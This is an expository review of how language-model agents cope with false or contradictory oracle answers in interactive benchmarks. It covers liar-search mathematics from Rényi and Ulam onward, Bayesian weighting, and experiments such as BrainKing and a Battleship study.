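# How AI agents cope with wrong and contradictory answers in interactive evaluations

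## Oracles, noise and verification

An interactive evaluation is a test in which an AI agent has to gather some of the information it needs before it can answer. An agent here is a language model that works in steps. It asks a question or calls a piece of software, reads the result, and chooses its next step. The test has a hidden fact or goal, something that replies to the agent, a limit on the number of turns, and a score at the end. An exam-style benchmark instead gives the model the whole problem at once. According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, the difference is that a model's actions in an interactive environment affect what it observes next and which outcomes it can still reach.

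The oracle is the part of the test that answers the agent's questions or judges its attempts. The agent normally treats the oracle's answers as true. In 2026, several research groups built evaluations that deliberately falsify some of these answers to see whether the agent checks its evidence and still reaches the right result.

*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses an oracle of the ordinary, truthful kind. Its test consists of 46 situation puzzles, which are short, seemingly paradoxical stories with a hidden explanation. The model under test has 20 rounds, and in each it either asks a yes/no question or submits an explanation. A second language model, which has the solution, replies "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant" to questions and "correct" or "incorrect" to submissions. Formally, every action a has a cost c(a), the total cost may not exceed a budget B, and the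 score is the share of puzzles where the submitted answer matches the hidden one. All six models scored 0% when they had to answer from the story alone. With 20 rounds, the best of them, Gemini-3-flash, solved 30.4%. The models therefore depended on the oracle for every puzzle they solved, and a false answer would have corrupted their only source of information beyond the story.

### What plays the oracle

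The term "oracle" is older than language-model agents. In *GuessWhat?!* (2016), a game about finding an object in a picture, the "oracle" knows which object it is, and the "questioner" narrows down the possibilities by asking questions that the oracle answers with Yes, No or N/A. Guessing games are the cleanest setting for the subject because one can list exactly which possibilities, called the candidate set, remain after each answer.

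The oracle is messier in a work task. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates technical support for a telephone company. In one task, a customer has no mobile data. The agent can look up the customer's account and switch on roaming. A second language model plays the customer and can read the status bar of a mock phone or turn off its airplane mode when the agent asks. The agent therefore depends on both its own tools and the customer's reports. When the conversation ends, a program checks the final state of the mock phone and the databases to see whether the service works.

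An oracle may also judge whether the agent's attempt is right. In the mathematics part of *Interactive Benchmarks*, the model can submit a single lemma and learn whether it holds, which lets it abandon a bad line of reasoning early. Programming contests have a similar arrangement. *InteractBench* (2026) breaks it down into a solver, an "interactor" that replies to the solver, a hidden test case, a message protocol and a query budget.

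Judges differ, sometimes by a lot, so a score from an interactive evaluation depends on the oracle as well as the agent. In one of Yue and colleagues' tasks, an agent rebuilds a web page from a vague description and gets yes/no feedback on each version. When they replaced the vision model that wrote the descriptions, gave the feedback and scored the pages, the average score of Grok-4.1-fast fell from 57.22 to 31.28. The ranking of the four models they compared stayed about the same.

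### Errors that nobody planned

Designers have usually assumed that the oracle is always right. *Active Clustering with Model-Based Uncertainty Reduction* (2014) points out that earlier work on sorting images by asking people consistently made this assumption, although crowd workers got about 1.2% of questions about faces and 1.9% of those about leaves wrong.

Language models in the customer's role do worse by some counts. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 40% for their simulated retail customers (12% for critical errors) and 16% for their telephone customers (6% for critical errors). The telephone customers have a mock phone, which leaves them less room to improvise. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same type, used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors by several candidate simulators. With the simulator it adopted and one of the tested agents, 62.8% of conversations contained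 an error by the simulated user, and 23.9% contained one that affected the result. By contrast, human reviewers for *AppWorld-UL* (2026) found only 4 wrong replies among 312 (1.3%).

Part of this gap arises because J-tau counts conversations and AppWorld-UL counts replies. If each reply independently had a 1.3% chance of being wrong, about 23% of twenty-reply conversations would contain at least one error. The tasks and the standards of judgment also differ, so I would not attribute the rest of the gap to simulator quality.

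Such errors can spoil an agent's score even when the agent has done nothing wrong. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, lists ways this can happen. A simulated caller may hang up in the same turn that it gives the decisive detail, so the agent can't act on it. Or the caller may get stuck in a loop and repeat a request that the agent has already fulfilled. The agent then fulfils it again, which creates a duplicate entry in the database and causes the final comparison to fail.

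### Noise on purpose

Noise injection lets designers study this problem experimentally. They deliberately change some of the oracle's answers, at a known place or rate, and then compare a clean run with a perturbed run of the same task. They keep the task solvable because we learn nothing about an agent from its failure at an impossible task.

The simplest kind of noise flips each answer from Yes to No, or the reverse, with probability ε. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) catalogues a wider range, based on logs of real conversations between users and agents. User noise includes ambiguous instructions and instructions that conflict from one turn to the next. Tool noise includes failed calls, incomplete replies, factual errors and misleading content.

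Some of these faults are easier to detect than others. A failed call usually comes with an error message, and a vague reply looks vague, but a flipped answer looks exactly like a true one. An agent can detect contradictory replies only if it can still see the earlier reply and compares the two.

All the noise discussed here is accidental, the kind that a confused customer or an outdated database produces. A deliberate attack comes from someone who wants the agent to do a particular thing and who will adapt when the agent resists. The noise used by Wang and colleagues blurs this distinction. They took their types of noise from real logs, but then tuned their noise generator's instructions to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent, OpenAI's o3, while keeping the tasks solvable. They froze those instructions and used them for every model. Their noise therefore probably lowers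 an agent's performance more than everyday accidents would. Theorists also call errors "adversarial" when they mean only that the errors may fall in the worst possible places.

### When asking again helps

Verification is any action that tests evidence the agent already has, such as repeating a question, asking a related one, or consulting another source. Which of these is worth a turn depends on the pattern of errors.

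Random errors occur independently each time the agent asks a question. If ε is 0.1 and the agent takes the majority of three answers, the majority is wrong only when at least two answers are wrong. The probability of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. With five answers it falls below 1%. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) describes the same remedy for sorting n items with unreliable comparisons. If every comparison is repeated a number of times proportional to log n, the majorities are right with high probability. This adds a factor of log n to the number of comparisons, which cleverer algorithms avoid.

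An error is persistent if the same question always gets the same wrong answer. *Towards a Query-Optimal and Time-Efficient Algorithm for Clustering with a Faulty Oracle* (2021) studies an oracle with persistent errors that is right with probability 1 − ε. If the chance of error is 10%, it stays at 10% however often the agent repeats the question, so only a different question or a different source can help. In *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025), errors on different pairs of items are independent, so an agent that doubts whether A comes before B can compare both with a third item, C. Even so, the paper's algorithm aims only for an approximately sorted list.

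*Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) ties the independent kind to measurement error, for which a laboratory instrument is the natural example. A language model acting as an oracle is harder to classify. Yue and colleagues ran their judge at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, so the same question in the same context would tend to produce the same mistake, though a new wording might not. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests whether models' probability estimates obey the laws of probability, has a way to separate persistent error from error that varies with wording. It puts each question in three wordings and treats the deviation from the law as r = μ + e, where μ depends on the question and e on the wording. The scatter between wordings gives the variance σ² of e. To find the persistent part, one averages the three deviations, squares the result,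 subtracts σ²/3 (the noise that remains after averaging), and averages over many questions. The same calculation would work for an oracle whose true answers are known.

A benchmark's designer determines, sometimes unintentionally, whether an agent can correct a wrong answer by repeating the question. Repeating it works if the software flips only one reply, but if the designer writes the false value into the database, every later lookup of that record returns the same error.

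Asking again also uses up turns. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) studied how models handle this trade-off in a simulated search for good proteins. The agent has 60 measurements, each with a random error of about 7%, and can use each one to test a new candidate or retest an old one. In their main study, which used an artificial landscape, a simple scripted rule used 24% of its measurements on repeats. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used between 75% and 94%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14% and often chose its winner based on a single reading. All five models tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol, ended with a worse candidate than the scripted rule.

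The models that repeated measurements most were not doing so mainly out of caution. When Karim and Keon made every reading exact, these models still used half or more of their measurements on repeats. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the habit, but a summary of past readings hardly did, which suggests that they repeated measurements because they lacked new ideas. A repeated question in an agent's log is therefore weak evidence that the agent suspected anything was wrong.

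### Sixteen candidates, four questions

Suppose the hidden fact is a number from 0 to 15, in this case 11. An agent can find it with four yes/no questions if each one halves the set of candidates. The oracle gives the wrong answer to the second question.

| Question | True answer | Answer received | Numbers still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it 8 or more? | Yes | Yes | 8 to 15 |
| Is it in 4–7 or 12–15? | No | Yes | 12 to 15 |
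| Is it 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14 or 15? | Yes | Yes | 14, 15 |
| Is it odd? | Yes | Yes | 15 |

The agent ends with exactly one candidate, and it is the wrong one. The answers cannot contradict each other, because four yes/no answers can form sixteen patterns and each pattern matches a different one of the sixteen numbers. A flip therefore only turns one number's pattern into another's. An agent that reasons perfectly from these answers will say 15. If it knew that ε was 0.1, it could calculate that the probability of all four answers being right is only 0.9⁴, about 66%, but it would have no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

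A contradiction can appear only if the agent asks more than the minimum number of questions. Suppose it asks a fifth question, "Is it 15?", and the answer is No. No number now fits all five answers, so the agent can infer that at least one is false, but not which one. If exactly one is false, the number could be 7, 11, 13 or 14, depending on which of the first four answers was false, or 15 if the fifth was.

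Repeating the second question instead would expose a random error, since the oracle would now probably say No, and a third try would break the tie. If the error is persistent, repeating the question does harm, because the agent gets a second Yes and becomes more confident in 15. The agent also can't tell in advance that the second question is the one to repeat, and repeating all four takes eight questions, plus a ninth to settle the disagreement. Mathematicians have studied since 1961 how few questions can guarantee the truth when some answers may be false.

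### Noticing, finding out, finishing

The fifth question in the example lets the agent notice a fault. The agent must then ask further questions to find out which of the five remaining numbers is right, and name that number before its turns run out. A final score of right or wrong doesn't measure these abilities separately. An agent that noticed the conflict but ran out of turns gets the same zero as one that never noticed it, and an agent that picked 11 from the five by luck gets full marks.

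Such abilities can diverge even when the oracle is truthful. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, gave models problems with facts missing. In the logic problems, the models mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one in only 0.6% of cases. But no model named exactly the right set of missing facts in more than 40% of problems when two were missing, or in more than 20% when three were. Models also differed in how well they used the answers. Given the same finished game of Twenty Questions, some identified the target much more reliably than others. Huang and colleagues therefore record separately whether the collected facts determine the answer and whether the model gives it. They leave inconsistent and noisy replies to future work, so their figures don't show how far the abilities diverge when the oracle gives false answers.

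In evaluations that falsify answers, recovery means succeeding despite the injected noise. The recovery rate is the share of successful clean runs that still succeed when perturbed. *AMIGO* (Wang and Mahjoubfar, 2026) uses it to score a guessing game over images. Relative degradation is the fall in the overall score divided by the clean score. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks in clean runs. Under noise, it solves 30 of those 50, plus 10 that it had failed before. Its recovery rate is 60%, while its score drops from 50 to 40, a relative degradation of 20%. Both measures would overrate an agent that distrusts every answer and has turns to spare. The false-distrust rate detects this habit by measuring how often an agent rejects a correct answer.

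## Searching with a lying answerer, from 1961

Mathematicians have known for decades how well the best possible questioner can do when some answers are false. Rényi (1961), in *On a Problem of Information Theory*, described a game in which one player uses yes/no questions to find out what the other is thinking of. A given percentage of the answers are wrong because the answerer misunderstands the question or doesn't know the facts. Stanisław Ulam posed a similar puzzle in his 1976 autobiography. He asked how many questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if the answerer may lie once or twice. Twenty are enough if every answer is true. Pelc (2002), in *Searching games with errors*, a survey of the field, calls this the Rényi–Ulam game and says that most later papers, including several of Pelc's own, credited only Ulam.

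A "lie" in this literature is any false answer, intentional or not. Rényi's practical examples were finding the one broken component in a machine using tests that are sometimes wrong, and diagnosing a patient from unreliable laboratory results.

### Counting the answer sequences

Suppose the questioner wants to be certain of finding one object among N with q questions, and at most one answer may be false. Fix the questioner's strategy, so that each question depends only on the answers so far. For any given object, the oracle can then produce q + 1 different sequences of answers: one without a lie, and one for each of the q places where a lie could fall. No sequence may belong to two objects, since the questioner couldn't tell them apart. The N objects therefore need N(q + 1) separate sequences, while q yes/no answers can form only 2^q. Hence

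2^q ≥ N(q + 1).

If up to k answers may be false, the factor q + 1 becomes the number of ways to place at most k lies among q answers. For k = 2, that number is 1 + q + q(q − 1)/2.

Six questions are too few for 16 objects, because they allow only 2⁶ = 64 answer sequences and 16 × 7 = 112 are needed. Seven questions allow exactly as many as are needed: 2⁷ = 128 = 16 × 8. A Hamming code, a standard error-correcting code, gives seven questions that work. Whitty's *The Asymptotic (Half) Liar Formula* shows how to find the lie using a diagram of seven points and seven lines. The table below finds it by arithmetic for the earlier example, where the hidden number is 11 and the oracle answers the second question falsely. The first four questions are the same as before. For each of the last three, the true answer is Yes when an odd number of three earlier questions have the true answer Yes.

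| Question | Answer received | Do the earlier answers agree? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is it 8 or more? | Yes | |
| 2. Is it in 4–7 or 12–15? | Yes (false) | |
| 3. Is it 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14 or 15? | Yes | |
| 4. Is it odd? | Yes | |
| 5. Is it 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9, 14 or 15? | No | No: answers 1, 2 and 3 imply Yes |
| 6. Is it 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 13 or 15? | No | No: answers 1, 2 and 4 imply Yes |
| 7. Is it 1, 2, 5, 6, 8, 11, 12 or 15? | Yes | Yes: answers 1, 3 and 4 imply Yes |

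Only answer 2 is in both failed checks and not in the successful one. If there is just one lie, it must be answer 2, and changing it to No gives 11.

This takes two fewer questions than asking each of the four basic questions twice and then settling any disagreement. Because all seven questions are different, the method works equally well whether the false answer is a random error or a persistent one. Pelc also studied persistent errors, in a game where the questioner may not repeat a question. With one lie and more than three objects, a questioner who adapts to the answers needs the same number of questions as when repeats are allowed.

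If one lie is possible, 24 questions can't be enough to identify one of Ulam's million numbers, because they allow only about 16.8 million answer sequences and the game requires 25 million. With 25 questions, there are 33.6 million sequences and the game requires 26 million. This count doesn't prove that a strategy exists, but Pelc found one, so allowing one lie raises the number of questions needed from 20 to 25. Two lies require 29 questions and three require 33. After the ninth, each additional lie requires exactly three more questions.

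Simple comparisons also work. In *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures*, Rivest, Meyer and colleagues allowed only questions of the form "Is it less than y?" To find one of N numbers despite up to k lies, they needed about log₂N + k log₂log₂N questions, plus a term that doesn't grow with N. With one lie, comparisons find one number among a million in the same 25 questions.

### Choosing the next question

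The questioner can use the same count to choose each question. In a method that Pelc credits to Elwyn Berlekamp, every candidate has a "volume", the number of answer sequences it could still produce. In the one-lie game with m questions left, a candidate that fits every answer so far has volume m + 1. A candidate that contradicts one answer has volume 1, because the oracle would already have used its lie, and a candidate that contradicts two is ruled out. The questioner can't win if the total volume exceeds 2^m, so a good question splits the total as evenly as possible between the two answers.

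After the four basic questions in the example, 15 fits every answer, and 7, 11, 13 and 14 each contradict one. With three questions left, the total volume is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, exactly 2³, so each remaining question must split the volume evenly. "Is it 15 or 7?" splits it into 4 and 4, and the questioner can then always finish by the seventh question. The more obvious question, "Is it 15?", can fail because a No leaves five candidates, and two truthful answers can separate only four.

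Detecting a lie takes fewer questions than finding the object despite one. Pelc proved that if there may be up to k lies, k questions beyond the truthful minimum are enough either to find the object or to prove that the oracle lied. For a million numbers and one lie, that means 21 questions instead of 25. The questioner completes the ordinary search and then asks whether the result is right. A Yes confirms the result, because a wrong result would have required two lies, while a No proves that the oracle lied at some point.

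Such checks can wait until the end. Dumitriu and Spencer (2005), in *The Two-Batch Liar Game over an Arbitrary Channel*, considered a questioner who must ask questions in two batches, but can choose the size of each and sees the first set of answers before writing the second batch. Their strategy puts nearly all the questions in the first batch and uses a small second batch to correct errors. For a fixed number of lies and a long game, it lets the questioner search among almost as many objects as one who adapts every question. With 2²⁰ objects (just over a million) and two lies, 20 ordinary questions followed by nine corrective ones match the best adaptive total of 29. An agent in this game can therefore search first and verify later without needing extra questions, as long as it saves nine for verification.

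The questioner also needs fewer questions when only one of the two answers can be wrong. Pelc's example is an optical receiver that may miss a photon but never detects one that wasn't sent, so only its "no" can be wrong. With 2²⁰ objects and one lie of this kind, the questioner needs 23 or 24 questions, compared with 25 when either answer can be a lie.

### A liar with a quota

In a long conversation, the number of errors probably grows with the number of questions, so Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, allowed the oracle to lie in up to a fixed fraction r of its answers. They found a sharp threshold for r, below which the questioner can find the object with a number of questions proportional to log N. Above it, the questioner can't be certain of finding the object in a large enough set, however many questions the rules allow.

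*On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) analyzes the game when the questioner may ask only certain kinds of question. The table combines the two sets of results. Each entry is the fraction of lies below which the questioner can win for every N.

| Rule for the oracle | Any yes/no question | "Is it less than y?" | "Is the i-th binary digit 1?" |
|---|---|---|---|
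| Sees all the questions before answering | 1/4 | none | none |
| Answers one question at a time | 1/3 | 1/3 | none |
| As above, and never exceeds the fraction at any point | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

One strategy of Dhagat and colleagues shows where the one third comes from. The questioner keeps a trusted interval and asks whether the number is in its left half. If the answer is No, the questioner asks about the right half. Two Noes contradict the earlier answer that placed the number in the interval, so the questioner discards all three answers and goes back a step. Every discarded triple contains at least one lie, so an oracle that may lie in less than a third of its answers cannot make the questioner discard everything. The strategy takes roughly 2 log₂N/(1 − 3r) questions, or fewer than 60 for a million objects if a tenth of the answers may be false.

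When more than a third of the answers can be lies, the questioner is no longer guaranteed to get down to one object, but the answers are still useful. Pelc reports a result by Borgstrom and Kosaraju that, for any fraction of lies below one half, the questioner can narrow the search to a set whose size doesn't grow with N.

Questions about single binary digits fail for a different reason. The oracle can use all its lies on one digit, and questions about other digits won't reveal them. If the oracle sees all q questions in advance, the questioner must ask about every digit 2rq + 1 times to be sure that most answers are true. This limits the game to about 1/(2r) digits, which for r = 0.1 is five digits, or about 32 objects. Asking more questions doesn't help because the number of allowed lies grows too. Comparisons can handle only about five objects in this case. If the questioner can react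 to each answer, digit questions can handle about 512 objects and comparisons can handle any number.

Dhagat and colleagues recommend questions that combine several digits, especially questions about whether an odd number of them are 1. Questions 5 to 7 in the Hamming table do this. An agent that can look up only one field of a record at a time has much the same problem as someone who asks about one digit at a time. If one field is corrupted, the agent can't detect this from the correct values in the other fields unless the fields are related.

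### Lowering weights instead of deleting candidates

In Rényi's original version, each of the oracle's answers is false with probability ε, independently of the others, and there is no limit on the number of lies. No finite number of questions gives certainty, so the questioner has to keep track of probabilities. After each answer, the questioner applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each candidate's probability by the chance of hearing that answer if the candidate were the hidden object. That chance is 1 − ε if the candidate agrees with the answer and ε if it doesn't. The questioner then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, built this update into agents that play Battleship.

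Deleting every candidate that contradicts an answer is the same update with ε set to 0. In the example, an agent that deletes candidates would be certain of 15 after four answers. If ε is really 0.1, the probability of 15 is 0.66. The four numbers that contradict one answer, including the true number 11, have a probability of 0.073 each, and the other eleven have a combined probability of 0.05. An agent that always stopped after four answers would be wrong about a third of the time.

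Now suppose the agent asks "Is it 15?" and the answer is No. An agent that deletes candidates has none left and no record of which ones nearly fit the answers. An agent that lowers weights multiplies the weight of 15 by 0.1 and all the others by 0.9. The numbers 7, 11, 13, 14 and 15 then have a probability of 17.5% each, and further questions can decide among them. If this agent had instead asked the last three questions of the Hamming table, 11 would now have a probability of 72%. If all seven answers had agreed with a single number, its probability would have reached 99%.

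The weights also make it possible to compare questions before asking them. Let p be the current probability that the true answer to a question is Yes. The questioner will then hear Yes with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p. The usual measure of uncertainty is the binary entropy, H(x) = −x log₂x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The expected information from the question is

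H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε),

the uncertainty about what the questioner will hear, minus the part that comes only from the noise.

After the four answers in the example, each has a 90% chance of being true. Repeating any of these questions would yield 0.21 bits if errors are random and nothing if they are persistent. "Is it 15?" has p = 0.66 and yields 0.49 bits, more than any other question about these sixteen numbers. That makes it the best next question on average, though it was the wrong one in the one-lie game, where the questioner needed a guarantee for the worst case.

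The gain is largest when p is one half, where it equals 1 − H(ε). This is the capacity of the channel, the most information an answer can carry on average. For ε = 0.1, H(ε) is 0.47 and the capacity is 0.53 bits. Picking out one object in a million takes log₂1,000,000, or 19.93 bits, so the questioner needs about 19.93/0.53 ≈ 38 questions. Rényi proved that even questions about randomly chosen sets achieve this rate as N grows, for any fixed probability of success. For a particular N the formula is an approximation, and an agent that needs a very high probability of success should expect to ask a few more questions.

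By the same formula, the number of questions rises from 22 at an error rate of 1% to 72 at 20% and 168 at 30%.

### What repetition buys

Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer cuts a random error rate of 10% to 2.8%, but an ordinary search among a million objects takes twenty steps, and every step has to be right.

| Times each question is asked | Total questions | Chance that a majority is wrong | Chance that all twenty are right |
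|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10% | 12% |
| 3 | 60 | 2.8% | 57% |
| 5 | 100 | 0.86% | 84% |
| 7 | 140 | 0.27% | 95% |

An agent that skips the third question when the first two answers agree needs about 44 questions on average instead of 60, but its chance of success is still 57%. As with sorting, repeating every question often enough multiplies the total by a factor of log N. Pelc notes that better strategies avoid this.

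Repeating questions is wasteful because each repeat checks only one answer, while a well-chosen new question can check several earlier answers at once. With sixteen numbers and random errors in 10% of answers, the four basic questions find the right number 66% of the time. Asking each of them three times takes twelve questions and finds it 89% of the time. The seven Hamming questions find it 85% of the time.

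If all the errors are persistent, the last two columns of the table stay at 10% and 12% in every row. An agent that assumes the errors are random and hears the same answer three times will calculate the chance that the answer is false as 0.1³/(0.1³ + 0.9³), or about 0.14%. The actual chance is still 10%.

### What the questioner is supposed to know

All of these strategies require a known limit on the errors, whether k, r or ε, and in practice an agent usually doesn't have one. If it assumes there are no errors, it rules out the true candidate at the first false answer, and if it assumes too many, it uses up its turns rechecking true answers. It could estimate the error rate from the contradictions it meets, but that takes extra questions.

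The errors may not have a single rate either. *Twenty Questions with Random Error* (Zhou and Hero, 2025) covers an oracle whose behaviour depends on the question and which sometimes declines to answer. Zhou and Hero consider the game with random errors less well understood than the one with a fixed number of lies. The dependence on the question matters for the strategies above because the most efficient questions are often unnatural. A person or a language model is probably more likely to answer "Is it 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 13 or 15?" wrongly than "Is it odd?", and the extra errors could cancel the code's advantage.

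The other requirement is a list of candidates. In *On the Theory of Random Search*, Rényi (1965) describes a search problem in which the questioner knows the set that contains the hidden object. The list can be infinite, since Pelc also covers searches through all the positive integers, but it has to include the right answer. For a phone with no mobile data, an agent could list the likely faults and give each a weight. It could hardly do this for the hidden explanation of a situation puzzle. If the real fault is missing from the agent's list, truthful answers will eventually contradict every candidate, which will look to the agent just like an oracle that lies.

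## Language models face false answers and false challenges, 2023 to 2026

The strategies in the last section are for games in which some answers may be false. The first language models to play guessing games played under ordinary rules, as in Twenty Questions, where the answerer tells the truth. A model can then safely delete every candidate that contradicts an answer, so the game doesn't reveal that this habit is dangerous when an answer is false. Such a game can measure how efficiently a model asks questions, but not whether it would notice a contradiction, because truthful answers don't contradict each other.

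Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *Do Large Language Models have Problem-Solving Capability under Incomplete Information Scenarios?* They added false answers to the game and called the new version BrainKing.

### BrainKing

The player must identify a thing, such as a tiger or a guitar, with at most 20 yes/no questions and one final guess. Chen and colleagues took a public list of 78,890 things, had GPT-3.5 rate how common each one was, and kept the 10,000 most common. GPT-3.5 also wrote a chain of increasingly broad categories for each thing and named the other thing most similar to it. GPT-4 answered the players' questions.

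In easy mode, the player starts with a narrow category, such as big cats when the target is a tiger. Medium mode starts with a broader one, the whole cat family. Hard mode uses the narrow category again but includes two wrong answers, which describe the similar thing instead of the target. If the target is a tiger and the similar thing is a leopard, a player who asks whether the animal is often active in trees may be told "Yes."

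These errors are harder to handle than random flips because they all support the same rival. If the player gives every answer equal weight, it needs at least three true answers favouring the tiger to outweigh two false ones favouring the leopard, which means five questions on which the two animals differ. With four false answers, it needs nine. The game is still solvable if the category is narrow enough. By the counting rule for lies, 20 questions can guarantee success among at most 4,969 candidates if two answers are false, and at most 169 if four are.

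Chen and colleagues tested eleven models and also ran hard mode with three and four wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of games in which each model found the target.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard, 2 wrong | 3 wrong | 4 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.9 | 81.2 | 78.8 | 68.4 | 62.5 |
| Claude 2 | 85.4 | 78.7 | 68.3 | 61.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.8 | 69.4 | 63.7 | 55.2 | 45.7 |
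| BLOOM-176B | 76.5 | 69.3 | 65.5 | 58.4 | 53.5 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 68.4 | 61.2 | 55.7 | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Vicuna-33B | 57.6 | 52.0 | 47.8 | 32.3 | 26.7 |
| Falcon-180B | 55.0 | 54.4 | 51.0 | 37.2 | 31.5 |
| BLOOM-7B | 43.3 | 36.5 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 3.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 37.2 | 32.4 | 24.8 | 13.8 | 7.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 32.2 | 24.8 | 17.4 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 26.6 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 10.9 | 7.1 |

These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are not a guide to current systems, but the pattern is still informative. From easy mode to hard mode with two wrong answers, scores fell in relative terms by 5% for GPT-4, 20% for Claude 2 and 72% for BLOOM-7B.

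GPT-4 kept its accuracy by asking more questions. Its average rose from 5.6 questions in easy mode to 15.8 in hard mode, where a game without a guess in the first 20 questions counts as 30. Even if every game it lost in hard mode counted as 30, its wins in that mode must have taken about 12 questions on average, compared with at most 7 in easy mode.

In hard mode, the player is warned that the answerer will confuse the target with something similar and that answers to detailed questions are the least reliable, and is told that it may ask more questions. GPT-4's extra questions so don't show that it detected the errors. Chen and colleagues didn't test the warning with truthful answers, or false answers without the warning. The warning stayed the same when they compared two, three and four wrong answers, so that comparison better isolates the effect of the errors, and in it GPT-4 lost 16 points.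 BrainKing therefore measures how well a model copes with an oracle it knows to be unreliable, not whether it would become suspicious by itself.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether players recovered after a false answer, by having GPT-4 grade each game 1 or 0. They define a 1 as meaning that the player followed only the misleading direction, yet they treat high scores as good. The definition must be backwards, because a player who follows only the misleading direction cannot win. In the runs with three wrong answers, GPT-4 as a player scored 75.0 on this measure and won 68.4% of its games. Under the stated definition, those two figures could not add up to more than 100%.

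With the labels reversed, Falcon-180B recovered its line of questioning in 67% of games but found the target in only 37%. This would clearly show that a model can recover and still fail to find the target, but the labels are rough. BLOOM-176B supposedly recovered in 55.6% of games and found the target in 58.4%, and those figures can't both be right.

GPT-4 was the answerer, the judge of recovery and the top-ranked player. That may have helped it, because a player that would give the same answers about tigers as the answerer will meet fewer accidental errors on top of the planned ones. The human comparison is also weak. Nine volunteers took part, the three strongest played hard mode, and the human accuracy of 74.2% is the average of the highest volunteer score in each mode. Chen and colleagues compare this with 77.5% for GPT-4. That figure matches the average of GPT-4's scores in easy mode,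 in medium mode and with three wrong answers, although they define hard mode as having two wrong answers.

### Battleship with a fallible partner

In October 2025, Grand and colleagues published a two-player version of the board game Battleship in which false answers arise naturally. One player, the Captain, has to sink four ships hidden on an 8 × 8 grid. On each turn, the Captain either shoots at a square or asks a question, with a limit of 40 shots and 15 questions. The other player, the Spotter, sees the whole board but may answer only Yes or No.

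Wrong answers in this game are accidental, since the Spotter may misread the board or misunderstand the question. Grand and colleagues model the answers with the same kind of noise Rényi originally used, a channel that reverses each answer with probability ε.

First, 42 people played 126 games. The human Spotters answered 92.5% of 931 checked questions correctly. Some of their errors were useful. One Captain asked whether the orange ship was vertical, and the Spotter wrongly said Yes, which led the Captain to hit the green ship on the next shot.

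Captains sometimes noticed a problem with an answer. One asked if there was a ship "on or before c6 or d6", was told Yes, and then missed several times in that area. The Captain's next question began "you lied". In the following game, the partner explained that nobody had lied, because A2 was "on or before" those squares. The Captain could discover this misunderstanding because a shot in Battleship shows what is really in a square, whereas a BrainKing player has only the answerer to rely on.

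When models answered directly as Spotters, their accuracy ranged from 52.5% for GPT-4o-mini, about chance, to 92.8% for o3. This range excludes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored lower mainly because most of its replies broke the required format. Accuracy rose by an average of 14.7 percentage points when the models reasoned step by step and wrote a short program to compute each answer. Claude Opus 4 reached 94.4% this way.

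When using programs, GPT-5 got 2% of simple questions wrong, but 12% of questions that depended on earlier turns or had vague or ambiguous wording. A single ε averages over this difference. It also treats every error as random, but a Spotter that has misunderstood a phrase will probably misunderstand it again.

For the tests of Captains, GPT-5 was always the Spotter, and Grand and colleagues set ε to 0.1. They added three aids to the language model:

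- For questions, the model suggests up to ten, and a program runs each one on a sample of possible boards and picks the one with the highest expected information.
- For shots, a program picks the square most likely to contain a ship, given the weights of the sampled boards.
- For timing, a program compares the chance of a hit now with the chance after one more question.

The table shows the targeting score, which combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found and has a maximum of 1.

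| Captain | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
| With help on questions | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
| With help on shots | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| With help on both | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
| With help on both and on timing | 0.764 | 0.782 | not tested |

Human Captains scored 0.615. A simple rule that asked no questions and always shot at the likeliest square scored 0.614.

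Choosing better questions nearly doubled the expected information per question for Llama-4-Scout, from 0.24 to 0.47 bits out of a possible 0.53. It also cut the share of questions whose answers could give the Captain no new information from 18.5% to 0.2%. But the score barely improved until a program also chose the shots, because the smaller models received useful answers and failed to combine them. With all three aids, Llama-4-Scout beat the human players in 82% of matched games and GPT-5 in 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. GPT-5 gained little from the aids.

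The same approach worked in a version of *Guess Who?* with 100 characters and eight questions. Help with both the questions and the final guess raised GPT-4o's success rate from 61.7% to 90.0% and Llama-4-Scout's from 30.0% to 72.4%.

The experiments behind these gains don't test whether allowing for errors makes an agent robust to them. Grand and colleagues falsified no answers and tried no other value of ε, so they can't separate the benefit of tolerating errors from the benefit of careful bookkeeping. Their ε was slightly too cautious, assuming more errors than the 6% measured for GPT-5 as a Spotter.

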